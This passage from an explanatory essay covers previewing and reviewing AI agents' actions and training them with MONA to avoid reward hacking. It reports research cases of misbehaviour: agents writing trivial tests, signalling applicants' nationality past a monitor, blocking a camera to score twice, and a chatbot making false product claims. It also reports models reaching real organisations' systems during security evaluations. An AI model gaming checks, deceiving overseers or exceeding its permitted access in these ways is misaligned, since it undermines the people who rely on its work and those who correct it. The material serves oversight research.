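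Effects on people are hard to preview at any time. An outbox shows the exact text of 1,200 emails but not what readers will conclude from them. If the message makes customers trust the company slightly less, no record changes, and perhaps nobody complains. The company could send two versions to random groups and compare how many customers leave over the next year, but the results could only inform later emails, since these would already have been sent.

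Holding tool calls for review can miss an agent's failure to act, because there may be no call to hold. If a customer replies "please keep my account" and the agent never passes the message on, no tool call reaches the reviewer. *Veritas* (2026), which has a model write programs that grade agents' tasks, instructs the model to check that the necessary actions and communications happened, not just that the final result looks reasonable. For the account closures, a program could list every customer reply and require a recorded decision for each.

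Such a list covers only duties that have been written down. For example, in three of 141,006 security evaluation runs, Claude models reached real organisations' systems and treated them as part of the exercise. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the task's requirements did not tell the models to stop and ask when the environment contradicted its description.

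### Work that a reviewer can see but not judge

More information doesn't always help a reviewer. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players could see the whole board and thought the move was a blunder, but after the game they understood that it was brilliant. During the game, they might not have been able to tell it from a bad move.

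The final score in Go determines who won, but software has no equally reliable test before release. Krentsel and colleagues attribute this to a requirement gap, between what people want and the requirements they have written down, and a model gap, between the conditions assumed in testing and those in the real world. Even a mathematical proof closes neither gap, because it shows only that a program meets the written requirements under the assumed conditions.

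In one example, an AI system had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves values and returns them on request. The new version was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it had stopped storing the values. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program saved only the pattern's starting number and regenerated the values when asked. The requirements had never said that the store must keep whatever users give it, and real users' data wouldn't have followed the pattern.

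Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed. People often discover what they want only when they see a result. For example, a manager may realise that large refunds need human approval only when the agent pays the first one above €1,000. Writing down a judgement for every case in advance would require a complete list of the conditions that could matter. The model gap can't be certified as closed either, because tests based on a set of assumptions can't reveal what those assumptions leave out, and a more detailed model would still leave things out.

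In exceptional cases, the goal and the world are both limited enough to check every possible result. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs and one correct answer for each, so engineers can verify all of its sums, though those checks don't cover its power consumption.

Extra reviewers are therefore less useful than they seem if they all work from the same documents. They may catch more of the visible mistakes, which would raise *r*, but they can't supply a fact that the documents lack, so *f* stays the same. Ten people who check only the website's login dates will all miss the 90 app users.

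Krentsel and colleagues therefore want companies to release changes gradually, watch what happens, and revise the requirements, assumptions and tests when people reject the result. If nobody is available to settle an open question, the agent should take only reversible actions. Their argument rests on reasoning and case studies, and they did not measure how well this process works. The process is also less protective when steps are irreversible, because real-world evidence arrives only after somebody has borne the consequences. If an agent starts with a batch of 50 deletions, for example, checking the result can protect the other 1,150 customers but not the first 50.

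### Training agents on prepared effects

Staged effects could also help developers train agents that need less correction. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task in many ways, and training makes behaviour that earns a high score (the reward) more likely. If the score depends on real results, the agent's mistakes cause real harm during training. A staged task produces a record of the instruction, every prepared effect and the reviewer's verdict. The developer can use this record to grade how well the agent followed the instruction, then discard the effects, so a wrong refund wastes only computing time.

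The danger is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers didn't want. Farquhar and colleagues are mainly concerned with hacks that take several steps. Suppose an agent writes the program that will later check its list of deletions. If training rewards the agent for passing that check, it may learn to write a program that is too easy to pass, even if each step looks harmless.

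Their method is called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". If *s* is the current situation and *a* an action, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

reward(*s*, *a*) + expected sum of all later rewards

whereas MONA favours the one that maximises

reward(*s*, *a*) + approval(*s*, *a*)

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways the overseer considers sensible. It gains nothing in training from setting up a trick that earns reward three steps later, because that reward doesn't count towards the earlier action.

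### What the MONA experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three simplified tasks, giving both methods the same feedback in each main comparison. In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned rewards for correct tests, regardless of how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write very simple tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned a lower reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

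In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and sceptically for an English one, and the monitoring model detected almost none of this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

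In the third task, the agent had to push one box into a hole on a small grid, in view of a camera. Ordinary training produced an agent that blocked the camera with one box so that it could score twice. The agent trained with MONA pushed in a single box and stopped.

Approval worked only when it didn't depend on outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, an unchanging copy of the model decided on the loan, and the approval score depended on that decision. The agent again learned to signal nationality in the summary, and the copy responded to the signal.

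Staging effects on a branch makes it easy to run the rest of a task and grade the end state. Farquhar and colleagues warn that basing approval on such simulated outcomes gives up most of MONA's benefit. To keep that benefit, a developer would have to grade each stage by whether it seems right to the overseer, without letting a good final result raise the rewards for earlier stages.

MONA also usually reduces how much of the measured reward an agent earns, and the agent is unlikely to learn a strategy like AlphaGo's 37th move, because the overseer wouldn't have approved it in advance. Because of these drawbacks, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still detect and correct. The stakes of reward hacking have since risen. Krentsel and colleagues classify the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, by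 an OpenAI model undergoing a security evaluation, as reward hacking.

It is also uncertain how well MONA works with an imperfect overseer. Heath examined the published data for the camera task, where ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases. MONA led to no hacking and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9% of cases. He then replaced the ideal approval with scores from simple trained classifiers. In the best run, the agent never hacked but showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of cases. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. An agent that rarely succeeds also has little chance to cheat, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety.

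### Whether agents would learn to make previews look good

An agent rewarded for approved previews may learn to win approval rather than follow instructions. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their training method, MONA. They prove that MONA removes the agent's incentive to influence later rewards, but the agent still has an incentive to influence the current approval.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that ratings given straight after a conversation can train chatbots to give bad advice. The chatbots advised shoppers, played by a larger model that also rated the advice. The real value to the shopper was scored separately, with −1 for a purchase that didn't meet their requirement, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. When the ratings came straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose throughout training while the real value fell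 below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when none of the three on offer did.

One reply is that the raters relied on text the chatbot wrote, whereas an ordinary program can produce a preview, as in the dry run of the account closures. The agent then can't describe a payment of €140 as €70. But it can still take actions with faults that the preview doesn't show, so training may reduce only the visible violations.

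In the earlier illustration, 10,000 irreversible steps would include 100 violations, and the preview would reveal 90 of them. With *r* at 0.84, review would let about 24 of the 100 through. Suppose training removes nine-tenths of the visible violations and none of the hidden ones. About 11 would then get through, even though *f* would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.47 (9 of the remaining 19). Training would make things worse only if it also raised the number of hidden violations from 10 to 23 or more. The objection depends on whether training would do this, and a developer can find out only by using evidence from outside the preview to look for violations.

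A second reply is that deceiving an overseer is harder within one step than over many. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that a single action has less impact and offers fewer ways to undermine the evaluation. In the programming task, for instance, the agent sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test. Listing the answers made the code long, so a penalty on length discouraged this tactic.

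A reader of the post asked whether the agent would "basically hack the judges" and become useless. One of the paper's authors replied that the overseer could see the immediate result of each action and correct a mistake at the next step. Another reader suggested letting the overseer roll the action back. Staged effects make both correction and rollback possible, but a rollback helps only if the overseer recognises the mistake.

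Liang and colleagues instead propose showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge. With this change, the shopping chatbot's advice became valuable to shoppers and included the fact that no product had 8K resolution. Results were similar for restaurant and course recommendations, and the method also did better in a study with human participants.

This seems to contradict the loan experiment, where judging by outcomes brought the hacking back. The reason may be that the outcomes measured different things. In the shopping task, the outcome was whether the customer got a suitable product, which is what the designers wanted. In the loan task, the score rewarded discrimination. Seeing outcomes therefore helps if the overseer can recognise a good one, but it can hurt if the agent can score well by doing something wrong. For refunds, it is fairly safe to check whether the right customer received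 the right amount, but not to rely on an absence of complaints, because an agent could achieve that by making it hard to complain.

Real outcomes can also correct the overseer. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) found that trained verifiers failed when a system optimised against them, and that labels based on real results repaired them. The experiments used the smallest system that could show the effect, so they don't establish that the repair works for agents. Updating the overseer from outcomes also makes its approval partly depend on them again, and it is unclear how much of MONA's protection would remain.

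### Grading the account closures

A developer training an agent on the account closures could grade the list of accounts, the refunds and the deletions separately, and apply each grade only to the stage it assesses. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, so a step of 50 refunds may be better than one of 1,200. The grades should also cover omissions, such as unanswered customer replies.

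The developer should withhold some evidence from both the agent and the overseer, such as the mobile app's records for a random sample of accounts. If the sample repeatedly shows active customers in lists that received high grades, the agent is learning to make lists that look right in an incomplete preview. The developer should then stop training on those grades until the preview includes the app's records, and find another source of evidence to withhold.
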